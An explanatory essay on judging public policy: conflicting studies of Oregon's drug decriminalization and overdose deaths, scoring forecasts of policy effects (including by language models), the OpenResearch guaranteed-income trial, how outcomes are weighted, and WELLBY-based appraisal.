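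The two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Spencer's estimate works out at 0.39 extra deaths a month per 100,000 people and Joshi and colleagues' at 0.27, or about 16 and 11 deaths a month in a state of Oregon's size. Joshi and colleagues could not rule out that their result was due to chance, but that does not show that the law did no harm.

### The arrival of fentanyl

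Spencer assumed that nothing else happened in Oregon in early 2021 that affected overdose deaths. To check, Spencer went through a news report's list of the state's new laws and found only two that could conceivably matter, which raised the minimum wage and the cigarette tax. Neither seemed to explain the deaths, but a list of laws would not include a change in the drugs themselves.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far more potent than heroin, spread across the United States from east to west. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, tracked its spread using forensic laboratory reports on drugs seized by the police. For each state, they identified when fentanyl's share of those reports jumped. The first jumps in New England came in late 2014, while Oregon's came in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect.

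Synthetic control handles a shock like fentanyl's arrival badly. The method relies on the idea that a mix of donor states that matched Oregon in the past must share its hidden traits. But a good match before 2021 can't show how Oregon would respond to a shock that had not yet reached it, and many of the donor states had been through the same shock years earlier. The placebo test does not help much either. It can show that Oregon's path in 2021 was unusual, but one would expect an unusual path in a state where fentanyl had just arrived.

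Zoorob and colleagues estimated Oregon's counterfactual with a related technique, matrix completion, which can account for conditions that change over time. Deaths after the law were higher than expected by 1.83 per 100,000 people every half-year when the model left out fentanyl, a clearly significant difference. When the model included fentanyl's share of laboratory reports, deaths were lower than expected by 0.51, which could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval for this second estimate runs from 289 fewer deaths over 2021 and 2022 to 117 more.

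They also repeated one of Spencer's difference-in-differences calculations. The estimate fell from 0.25 extra deaths a month per 100,000 to 0.09 when they accounted for fentanyl. The interval around the new estimate, from −0.11 to 0.31, includes both zero and 0.25, so this calculation makes Spencer's result uncertain but does not refute it.

Keith Humphreys, a psychologist at Stanford, made a deeper objection in Scientific American's *Decriminalization Wasn't the Real Culprit in Oregon's Overdose Death Spike*. The adjustment treats the spread of fentanyl as unrelated to policy, which he thinks is probably wrong because open-air drug markets may have made fentanyl easier to get. If decriminalization brought in more fentanyl and the fentanyl killed people, holding fentanyl constant removes some of the harm the law did from the estimate. Zoorob and colleagues reply that fentanyl surged in all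 four neighbouring states at about the same time. They also note that Washington State decriminalized possession for a few months in 2021, and deaths there rose faster after it restored penalties. Humphreys considers that episode too short and too odd to show much.

Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, used data through 2023 and estimated about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon. They also question how Zoorob and colleagues measured fentanyl, which was by its share of the drug samples police send to laboratories. If 20 of 100 samples contain fentanyl, and police then make fewer arrests and send in 50 fewer samples of other drugs, fentanyl's share doubles to 40 percent with no more fentanyl on the street. Drug arrests fell sharply in Oregon, so a model that adjusts for this share may be adjusting partly for an effect of the law. Hall and colleagues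 still found that deaths rose when they used other measures of fentanyl.

City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece by an opponent of decriminalization, describes two further checks from the same paper. The method showed no comparable rise in California, Nevada or Idaho, where fentanyl was also spreading. When Hall and colleagues added a year of data to the model that Zoorob and colleagues preferred, that model also showed a significant increase in deaths.

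Others still doubt that the law was to blame. According to OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, a three-year project at Portland State University attributed the deaths mainly to fentanyl and the pandemic. The physician Lynn Webster, in *On Oregon’s “Failed Experiment”*, reports an April 2026 study that estimated the month in which each state's overdose trend changed. Oregon's changed in December 2019, 14 months before the law took effect, and neighbouring states had similar changes, mostly in the spring of 2020. This is good evidence that something other than Measure 110 started the rise, though the law could still have made it steeper. The early date also counts somewhat against the fentanyl explanation, because Zoorob and colleagues date fentanyl's jump in Oregon to 2021.

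The claim that decriminalization had no effect on deaths looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because it depended heavily on one measure of fentanyl. It is still very uncertain how many deaths the law caused, if any. The early studies also tested only half of the plan, since Oregon did not pay out most of the treatment money until after August 2022. Other outcomes were at stake besides deaths, including drug possession arrests, which fell by almost 60 percent in Oregon between 2020 and 2021, about twice the national fall.

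Oregon changed the law while researchers still disagreed. In an April 2023 poll, 63 percent of voters wanted criminal penalties back, according to OPB (2023). A campaign to change the law cited Spencer's 23 percent, though its spokeswoman said its point did not depend on either of that year's studies. On 1 March 2024 legislators approved a bill that made possession a misdemeanour with up to 180 days in jail, as Healthy Debate reports. It took effect on 1 September, four days before Zoorob and colleagues published their paper.

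### Seventy-three teams with the same data

Spencer studied the same law as Joshi and colleagues, using the same method and almost the same death records. The two studies reached opposite conclusions after choices about which deaths to count and when to stop counting, which would look minor to most readers. Some of the people who made such choices also had a stake in the answer. Haven Wheelock, a co-author of Joshi and colleagues' study, had led the ballot initiative for Measure 110, and a philanthropic funder of Zoorob and colleagues' work had supported its passage. Brandon del Pozo, Zoorob's senior co-author, told Scientific American that the funder had no part in the analysis.

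A larger experiment gives some idea of how much such choices matter. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams (161 researchers) use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams' answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organizers had recorded each team's decisions in detail, but those decisions explained very little of the variation.

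The sociologist Per Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data contained different measures of immigration and six measures of support, from health care to housing, and immigration could well reduce support in one area but not another. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right, since the vague question explains part of the spread, but officials often ask vague questions.

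Before the teams began, the organizers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used those answers to sort 71 of the teams and their 1,253 estimates. Of the estimates from teams that favoured tougher laws, 11.9 percent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 percent of those from teams that favoured relaxing them. The two groups' raw averages differed only slightly, but adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience widened the gap to the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of that adjusted gap.

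The 2022 analysis found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau say this is because the analysis held the teams' design decisions constant. If a team's views affect its results through its design decisions, comparing only teams that made the same decisions will hide most of the influence. Humphreys makes the same kind of objection to the fentanyl adjustment.

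The finding about ideology has not held up well. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, August 2026) reproduced the published numbers and traced them to a coding error that had in effect removed 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis. With those points restored, the link between views and results was no longer statistically significant. Stats and Society's commentary on the correction, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, grants that such bias may exist and claims only that this study failed to document it. The correction does not affect the 2022 finding that competent teams with the same data can disagree about the direction of an effect.

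Synthetic control offers some protection against this. Abadie and colleagues point out that a researcher can choose the donor pool and the weights without seeing any data from after the policy, and so without knowing which choices will produce which answer. Oregon's Measure 110 took effect 90 days after the vote. In that time researchers could have published which deaths they would count, for how long, and which states they would use as donors. They would also have had to foresee that fentanyl was about to arrive and pick a measure of it that did not depend on the number of arrests.

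## Forecasts of policy effects scored against later results

Supporters of a plan can write down how large an effect they expect on each outcome before the results arrive. Once a trial or natural experiment has produced results, anyone can compare them with the forecasts. Each trial tests only one plan, but a long record of scored forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust the forecaster about the next plan.

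### How to score a forecast

Outcomes come in different units, so researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. If annual earnings have an SD of $8,000, a gain of $900 is about 0.11 SD. The squared error of a forecast is

squared error = (forecast effect − reported effect)²

and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average over many forecasts. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts for a cash programme, in SDs:

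| Outcome | Reported effect | Enthusiast | Cautious forecaster | "No effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial security | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Employment | −0.05 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 0 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |
| MSE | | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The enthusiast correctly picked the outcome that would improve most, but would have scored better by predicting no effect on anything.

Scoring forecasts by squared error gives forecasters a reason to report honestly what they expect. Someone who thinks an effect is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 SD should expect a squared error of 0.01 if they forecast 0.1, and 0.02 if they forecast 0 or 0.2. The Brier score applies squared error to yes-or-no events. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

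Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecasts turn out right. About 80 percent of results should fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's 80 percent intervals. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, though. If half of all job programmes raise employment, a forecaster who gives every programme a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between them.

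The reported effect is an estimate. In the earlier example of a training trial with 1,000 people in each group, the standard error was $358, or about 0.045 SD, so even a forecast equal to the true effect would typically miss the reported effect by about that much. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the forecast's squared error.

### What people can predict

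DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where people predict research results. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. For example, if every forecast were twice the actual effect, the forecasts would still rank the policies correctly.

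Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help. Confident forecasters were less accurate than others. Some people did well across many studies, so a track record is probably a better reason to trust a forecaster than confidence or expertise in the field.

### Forecasts by language models

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether language models can also make such forecasts. Researchers often register a study publicly before they have results, describing what they will do and measure. Vivalt gave these descriptions to six models and asked them to predict the size of each effect, with a range. The studies, nearly all randomized trials, covered topics including AI tutoring, HIV medication and property tax appeals.

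A language model wrote the questions from the registrations alone, and a second model reviewed them. They produced 14,103 questions about 39 papers, but most did not correspond to a single number in the finished paper. After Vivalt matched questions to results, converted the results to standard deviations and screened out poor matches, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

Each model forecast only results released after its knowledge cutoff. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098. If the outcome were annual earnings with a standard deviation of $8,000, those errors would be about $420 and $780.

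Astra's forecasts had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. These baselines are needed because many effects in economics are small, so even a forecast of no effect can have a small error. On the questions with a known standard error, correcting for sampling error cut Astra's MSE from 0.024 to 0.015.

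For a more demanding comparison, Vivalt predicted each study's result in the 2020 collection of development studies from the others that had tested the same programme on the same outcome. The MSE was 0.095, far worse than Astra's, but effects in the older collection were also larger. After Vivalt scaled them down to match, the MSE fell to 0.035, and the remaining difference from Astra's could be due to chance (p = 0.12). None of these comparisons involved human experts, so the study shows only that the models beat simple rules.

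Vivalt excluded any paper whose findings had come out early, even in a seminar abstract or a news story, because a model trained on the findings would not be forecasting them. The models had no web access and were instructed to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the 39 papers but some from excluded papers, so the exclusions were worth making. A leak would probably produce unusually small errors on a few papers, so Vivalt also removed the papers with the most accurate forecasts one after another, up to half the sample. Every model still did better than the average-effect rule on the remaining papers.

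Some registrations included results from a small pilot, which is legitimate information but makes the task easier. Three of Astra's 21 papers had such results, and they supplied 611 of its 862 questions. Without those papers, Astra's MSE was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average-effect rule. Excluding them barely changed Astra's score because Vivalt gives each paper equal weight, but the question count makes the evidence look broader than it is.

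The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Their 80 percent intervals contained between 75 and 83 percent of results for five of the six models, but only 65 percent for the oldest, GPT-5.1. Errors tended to be larger where the intervals were wider, so a government could use interval width to decide which plans most need a trial. This calibration may not carry over to other fields. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested predictions for 7,207 registered medical trials and found that language models' 90 percent intervals contained only 58 to 70 percent of the results.

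### Simulated people

Another method is to have a language model simulate the participants in an experiment. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents and asked how they would answer after seeing different messages. They compared its predictions with the results of 70 American survey experiments involving almost 120,000 people. In a commentary, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were about twice as large. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

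If a model consistently doubles the size of effects, its users can halve its predictions, but they need scored forecasts of similar experiments to know whether the exaggeration is consistent. Checking that the simulated people give realistic answers doesn't show whether the model predicts effects accurately. Suppose support for a policy is really 60 percent without a message and 62 percent with it, an effect of two points. A simulation that gives 50 and 52 percent is ten points too low both times but gets the effect exactly right. Another that gives 59 and 64 percent is much closer to the real levels of support but puts the effect at five points.

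Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in a real experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions did, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the errors about effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

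The models were worse at simulating what people did than what they believed or supported. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). In one model's simulated data the correlation was 0.39, which overstates how closely people's actions followed their beliefs. All three models were small and are now old, and Li and Ji tested simulated people, not direct forecasts of effects like Vivalt's. Their result is still a good reason to score predicted effects against measured ones, though it doesn't undermine Vivalt's.

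### Predicting events and predicting effects

AI systems now have a strong record on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable on the benchmark from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of predicting world events. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices.

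The human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally do better in teams and with regular revisions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest here, but the objection is reasonable. But a more recent contest supports the benchmark's result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by just 0.26 points a question, a margin well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

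Most forecasting questions ask what will happen, not what difference a policy will make. A forecaster could predict Chicago's unemployment rate very well without knowing how a guaranteed income would change it. Conditional questions, such as "if the county adopts the programme, what will unemployment be?", come closer to asking about a policy's effect. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

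Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead about a policy's effect. If counties tend to adopt cash programmes during recessions, adoption will predict high unemployment without causing it. To estimate the effect, a forecaster would have to compare cases that are alike in every relevant respect except the programme. Natural experiments are difficult because they need the same comparison.

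### Plans that never resolve

If no government adopts a plan, forecasts of its effects can't be scored because there are no results to compare them with. Prediction markets refund conditional bets when the condition isn't met.

The missing results also distort the record. Suppose two plans would each improve an outcome by 0.10 SD, and a forecaster predicts 0.15 for one and 0.05 for the other. The government adopts the plan with the better forecast, gets 0.10, and concludes that the forecaster exaggerates. It never learns that the other forecast was too low. A forecaster who badly underestimated good plans could keep a respectable record, because the low forecasts would stop anyone from trying those plans. Governments could reduce the problem by occasionally piloting a plan with a poor forecast, though some plans, such as a new constitution or a war, can't be piloted.

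Even after a plan is adopted, a forecast's score can depend on which study one accepts. A forecast that Oregon's Measure 110 would cause no extra overdose deaths would have been wrong by 182 deaths on Spencer's published estimate for 2021, but about right on Zoorob and colleagues' model that included fentanyl.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around the problem that no one can observe what would have happened under a different policy by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, as often as they like. This should show whether AI systems can tell causes from correlations in the game, though not how well they would do with a real economy.

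### Effects that arrive late

A forecast that the vouchers in Moving to Opportunity would raise younger children's adult earnings would have scored well only after about two decades. A forecast of a lasting fall in arrests for violent crime would have looked right after four to seven years but wrong after ten to fifteen.

Researchers can try to project long-run effects from early ones, using the relationship between early and late outcomes in other data. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) checked such projections against nine long-run trials in developing countries and found that the projections tended to be too low. The method depends on measuring an early outcome that predicts the later one, and in Moving to Opportunity, test scores did not predict earnings.

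Accuracy on short-run effects is weak evidence of accuracy on long-run ones. Both kinds of forecast depend on knowing how people respond to incentives and information, and that most effects are modest. Long-run forecasts also require predicting whether an effect will fade, grow or appear only years later, which short-run scores don't test. Vivalt's sample probably contains few late results, because the rule against earlier disclosures excludes most long follow-ups of trials whose first findings are already public. Testing the models on old trials would not solve this, since the results may be in their training data.

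Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes a project to measure how quickly forecast accuracy declines at longer time horizons. Even a well-measured rate of decline might not hold when conditions change greatly. Alexander points out that forecasters with excellent records in other areas have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

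### Outcomes that nobody registered

Vivalt could ask only about outcomes that researchers had registered and score only those they later reported. If researchers register only the recipient's earnings in a cash trial, a forecaster can score perfectly and still fail to predict the effects on the rest of the household. An average score also weights all outcomes equally, so good forecasts of coupon use can offset bad forecasts of deaths.

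A forecast's squared error does not depend on whether the effect is desirable. But to show how often the studies found improvements, Vivalt reverses the sign of some outcomes in one chart so that a positive effect always counts as good. The direction is easy to choose for test scores, but harder for parents' hours of paid work, because someone has to decide whether a fall is an improvement. Vivalt also ranks interventions by their predicted effects, and notes that the ranking treats a change of one standard deviation as equally valuable for every outcome.

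## Whether trial evidence can settle which outcomes should count

Even a perfect forecast of a plan's effects would not settle how much weight each outcome should get. The OpenResearch trial of $1,000 monthly payments shows how much the judgment of a plan can depend on those weights.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimate that employment fell by 3.9 percentage points, working time by 1.37 hours a week and recipients' earnings by $1,800 a year. Participants recorded how they spent their days in a phone app, and leisure seems to have taken up more of the freed time than anything else. Time spent on childcare, exercise and job search barely changed.

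Supporters had hoped the money would let people hold out for better jobs. Spells without work lengthened by 0.8 months, on an average of 7.8, but the jobs people found were no better, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one.

Recipients' reported spending rose by $306 a month. People tend to forget purchases in surveys. After adjusting for this, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 38 to 50 cents of each extra dollar went on non-durable goods and 18 to 24 cents on more durable ones. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security, but these soon faded. Recipients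 used hospitals and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

### Two verdicts on the same estimates

Two of the researchers drew different lessons for policy. In Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Sarah Miller advises governments that want better health to start with health policies. Elizabeth Rhodes stresses that the money gave people the flexibility to pursue their own goals. These views are compatible, but an official who heard only one might form a very different impression of the trial from an official who heard only the other.

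Campaigners disagree more sharply, and their dispute is partly about facts. Foundation for Government Accountability's *Guaranteed Failure* argues that guaranteed income programmes reduce work without improving health, and that states should ban them. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) lists shorter hours among the benefits, under the heading "Less overtime, more family time". It points out that single parents in the OpenResearch trial were 18 percent less likely to hold two jobs and spent more time with their children. But Vivalt and colleagues found that, among recipients as a whole, the fall in work came mostly from people leaving their main job, and that parents in general did not spend more time on childcare.

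Suppose two readers accept every estimate and judge the trial only by the change in work. They can leave out the payment itself, which cancels out as a transfer, and the extra spending, which is the payment being used. A loss of 1.37 hours of work a week frees about 71 hours a year. If w is the value in dollars of a free hour, the weighted sum is

V = −1,800 + 71w

A reader who cares only about earnings sets w, the dollar value of a free hour, at zero and gets −$1,800 per recipient per year, while a reader who sets it at $40 gets +$1,040. The result changes from negative to positive at w = 1,800/71, or about $25.

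The switching value depends on the estimates. Vivalt and colleagues summarize the fall in work as one to two hours a week, which gives a wide range of switching values.

| Fall in weekly hours | Hours freed per year | Value of a free hour at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | $35 |
| 1.37 (main estimate) | 71 | $25 |
| 2 | 104 | $17 |

Including the other adults in the home makes little difference. Household working time fell by 2.31 hours a week and household earnings fell by $3,300 a year, so the verdict changes when each hour not worked is valued at about $27.

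Lost earnings divided by lost hours is roughly a wage, so the two readers disagree about whether an hour away from work is worth more than the pay it costs. Recipients who chose to work less presumably thought it was. In their conclusion, Vivalt and colleagues say that their results support both sides of the debate and ask policymakers to remember how highly recipients value time away from work.

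Choices like these are some evidence of what recipients want, though many could not choose their hours freely, since 44 percent of those with jobs at the start would have preferred to work more or fewer hours. A commissioner could also accept that recipients value the time at more than $25 an hour and still think the public, which pays for the programme, has its own interest in people working.

### Value choices inside a trial

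Researchers make value choices well before anyone interprets the results. Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, writes that what works depends on "for whom and for what purpose", so finding out what works is partly a matter of values. He borrows an example from the economist Jean Drèze. A trial in India might show that giving schoolchildren eggs improves attendance, learning and nutrition. Vegetarian groups would still oppose the policy, because they object to something the trial would not measure.

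The OpenResearch team measured far more outcomes than most, but they still had to decide whether an increase in each was good or bad before averaging related ones into an index. They classed longer unemployment as negative. Most people would agree, but someone who thinks poor workers take bad jobs too quickly might prefer longer searches.

Averaging also requires weights. The team's index of job quality combined 35 questions in six groups and weighted each group equally. Hourly pay and whether a person did any informal work each formed their own group, so they had the same influence on the index. The choice of weights hardly mattered in this trial because no part of job quality changed much. If pay had risen while informal work became more common, the weights could have determined whether jobs counted as "improved".

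The choice of period mattered more. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but not by the end. In its online surveys, the team gave the third year half the weight, the second year 30 percent and the first 20 percent, because it was mainly interested in lasting effects and the pandemic had disrupted the first year. If a programme raised life satisfaction by 0.2 points in its first year, had no effect in its second and lowered it by 0.1 in its third, the average effect would be −0.01 with the team's weights and +0.03 with equal weights. Equal weights make more sense for a reader who thinks a year of relief is worth having even if it doesn't last.

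A trial's eligibility rules determine whose outcomes are measured. The trial enrolled adults aged 21 to 40 whose household income was at most three times the federal poverty level. The organizers excluded households on disability benefits or in subsidized housing so that nobody would lose that support. As a result, the estimates leave out some people whom a permanent programme might affect most.

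Finally, in an average effect, a dollar gained by one person offsets a dollar lost by another. Suppose a policy raises one person's income from $100,000 to $130,000 and cuts another's from $10,000 to $5,000. Average income rises by $12,500. If the researcher instead measures income in logarithms, which treat equal percentage changes as equal, the changes are +0.26 and −0.69, so average log income falls. Deaton points out that a policy can succeed on one scale and fail on the other. In the OpenResearch trial, earnings seem to have fallen less among people with children and among those below the poverty line, so a reader who worries most about those groups' earnings would judge the programme less harshly than one who looks only at the average.

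### Asking the people affected

Researchers could try to get the weights from the people a plan affects. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes an attempt. GiveWell recommends charities to donors, so it has to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that raise incomes. It had been using the median of its staff's weights. In 2019 it paid a research organization, IDinsight, to question about 1,820 people in Kenya and Ghana. They were very poor, with average consumption of $329 per person a year (Redfern, Li and colleagues, *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, 2024).

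In one set of questions, respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and said how much they would pay, in instalments, for a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for people aged five and over. Dividing by the change in risk, 0.005, gives roughly $40,800 per death averted for the younger group and $33,800 for the older.

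Another set asked respondents to choose between programmes for their community. For example, programme A saves six young children and gives $1,000 to each of five families, while programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 to each of ten. Anyone who picks A values the sixth child's life at more than $5,000 in cash to other families. The interviewers then raised the cash amount to see whether people switched. IDinsight converted the answers into weights, setting the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1.

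| | Averting the death of a child under 5 | Averting the death of someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |

Under both methods, respondents put a higher value on preventing deaths than GiveWell's staff did, and they ranked young children above older people, the opposite of the staff's ranking. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* notes that adopting the answers in full would raise charities that save young children in GiveWell's rankings and lower GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

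The numbers are unreliable, however. Only 34 percent of respondents correctly said that 1 in 100 was a larger risk than 2 in 1,000, which is worse than guessing. IDinsight excluded people who failed a basic test of understanding from the willingness-to-pay results. But in pilot surveys, people would pay only about twice as much for a vaccine 30 times as effective, which would cut the implied value of a life to a fifteenth. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk the interviewer mentions. Some respondents may also have said what they thought would sound decent. In practice, people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, though GiveWell notes that they may misjudge how well it works.

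In the choice between programmes, 38 percent always chose to save the children, even against $10 million in cash transfers, while 8 percent always chose the cash. Some of the 38 percent said that life was sacred and that nobody could compare it with money. Their answers raise the average a great deal, but recording them as a very high price misstates their view, because they rejected putting any price on life. A majority vote would avoid averaging them in, since the other 62 percent would accept cash at some level, but choosing a vote over an average is also a decision about whose views should prevail.

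Even a flawless survey would establish only what respondents prefer. To conclude that GiveWell ought to use 318 because these people value a child's life at 318 doublings of consumption, one needs the premise that recipients' preferences should set the weights. Asking respondents whether they agree would not help, because their answer would have authority only if their preferences already did. GiveWell acknowledges the problem, saying that deferring to recipients' preferences makes more sense for somebody who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one wants than for somebody who thinks it has an objective standard.

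There are still good reasons to give the answers some weight. Respondents know better than a charity's staff in California what an extra $1,000 does for a household like theirs, which is relevant to the instrumental value of money whether or not their preferences should count. Deaton adds that donors often assume they know what is good for poor people without evidence that poor people agree. After the survey, GiveWell provisionally raised its weight on preventing deaths, but this had little effect on its 2019 recommendations. In setting its 2020 weights, GiveWell also considered donors' preferences. It valued young children slightly more relative to older people and left the trade-off between preventing deaths and increasing consumption essentially unchanged.

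### Taking objectives from above

British officials leave this question to decision makers. The UK government says that the Green Book helps officials compare ways of achieving objectives that decision makers have chosen, and does not itself set objectives or make policy decisions. Broad, long-term aims are set out in policies. The government uses the term "golden thread" for the alignment of a portfolio's objectives with those policies, and of the objectives of its programmes and projects with the portfolio.

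The choice of objectives can decide the result before anyone weighs costs and benefits, because officials must drop any option that does not achieve the objectives. If ministers wanted to raise employment, a guaranteed income with effects like those in the OpenResearch trial would fail at this stage, and officials would not need to decide what free time is worth. If ministers wanted to give poor families more control over their time, the same scheme could pass and a job-training scheme might fail.

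This division of labour lets voters hold ministers responsible for the aims, while officials answer for the analysis. But it doesn't test the aims themselves. The aims trace back to a policy, which the guidance defines as a "statement of intent". Officials can supply research to help ministers form their objectives, but the ministers still have to choose. Value judgments are also built into the method, since it counts only benefits to UK residents and gives later benefits less weight.

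### How trials can narrow the disagreement

Many disputes that look like conflicts of values are partly disagreements about facts, which trials can resolve. Some people oppose cash aid because they expect recipients to stop working. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash* (Knight, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 115 studies in low- and middle-income countries, which found that cash increased work on average. Someone who opposed cash aid in those countries only because they expected it to reduce work now has a reason to support it, even if their values haven't changed.

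The OpenResearch trial similarly weakened an argument on the other side. Before the trial, supporters could defend shorter hours as a means to better jobs or more education. It found no improvement in jobs and no significant overall gain in education, so supporters now have more need to argue that the free time is valuable in itself. The two sides still disagree, but it is clearer that they disagree about the value of free time.

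Trials can also reveal effects that make people reconsider what matters to them. Early analyses of the American income experiments of the 1970s reported that payments broke up marriages, an effect that someone thinking only about poverty and work might not have considered. Vivalt and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Newly unearthed records rewrite the history of North America's basic income experiments* that a re-analysis using newly digitized records has overturned the accepted findings of the early North American experiments on divorce, working hours and happiness. People who turned against guaranteed income because of the reported divorces may therefore have relied on a mistaken finding.

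Sometimes two goals conflict less than people assumed. Rhode Island selected some unemployment claimants at random for a programme to help them back to work. In *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*, Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026) studied 23,549 people and found that selection raised annual wages by $1,153 and shortened benefit claims by nearly two weeks. The state saved $2.64 for every dollar it spent. A politician who cares about workers' pay and one who cares about the budget can both support the programme without agreeing on how to weigh the two goals. When a plan improves every outcome on the list, V is positive whatever positive weights people choose.

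When a plan has both good and bad effects, people who weigh those effects differently may still reach the same verdict. If one reader values a free hour at $5 and another at $15, both would count the OpenResearch trial's change in work as a loss, even if recipients had cut their work by two hours a week. They would need to settle their difference only if a better estimate moved the switching value (the value of a free hour at which the verdict changes) to between $5 and $15.

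## Reported wellbeing as the standard for judging plans

When researchers asked people in Kenya and Ghana to compare saving lives with raising incomes, the answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Some economists would instead ask people a simpler question, how satisfied they are with their lives, and use the answers to weight outcomes. If unemployment lowers people's satisfaction twice as much as a noisy street does, it gets twice the weight, so officials don't have to decide how bad each is.

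Britain's Office for National Statistics asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). A WELLBY is one point on that scale, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = people affected × average change in life satisfaction × years it lasts

### An appraisal in WELLBYs

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Suppose a support programme costs £4.5 million and a trial finds that it raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years. That is 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.16 million after discounting the second year at the Treasury's rate of 1.5 percent, so the benefits exceed the cost. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the benefits are £3.97 million, which is less than the cost. The benefits are also less than the cost at £13,000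 per WELLBY if the effect halves in the second year, because the remaining 300 WELLBYs are worth about £3.9 million.

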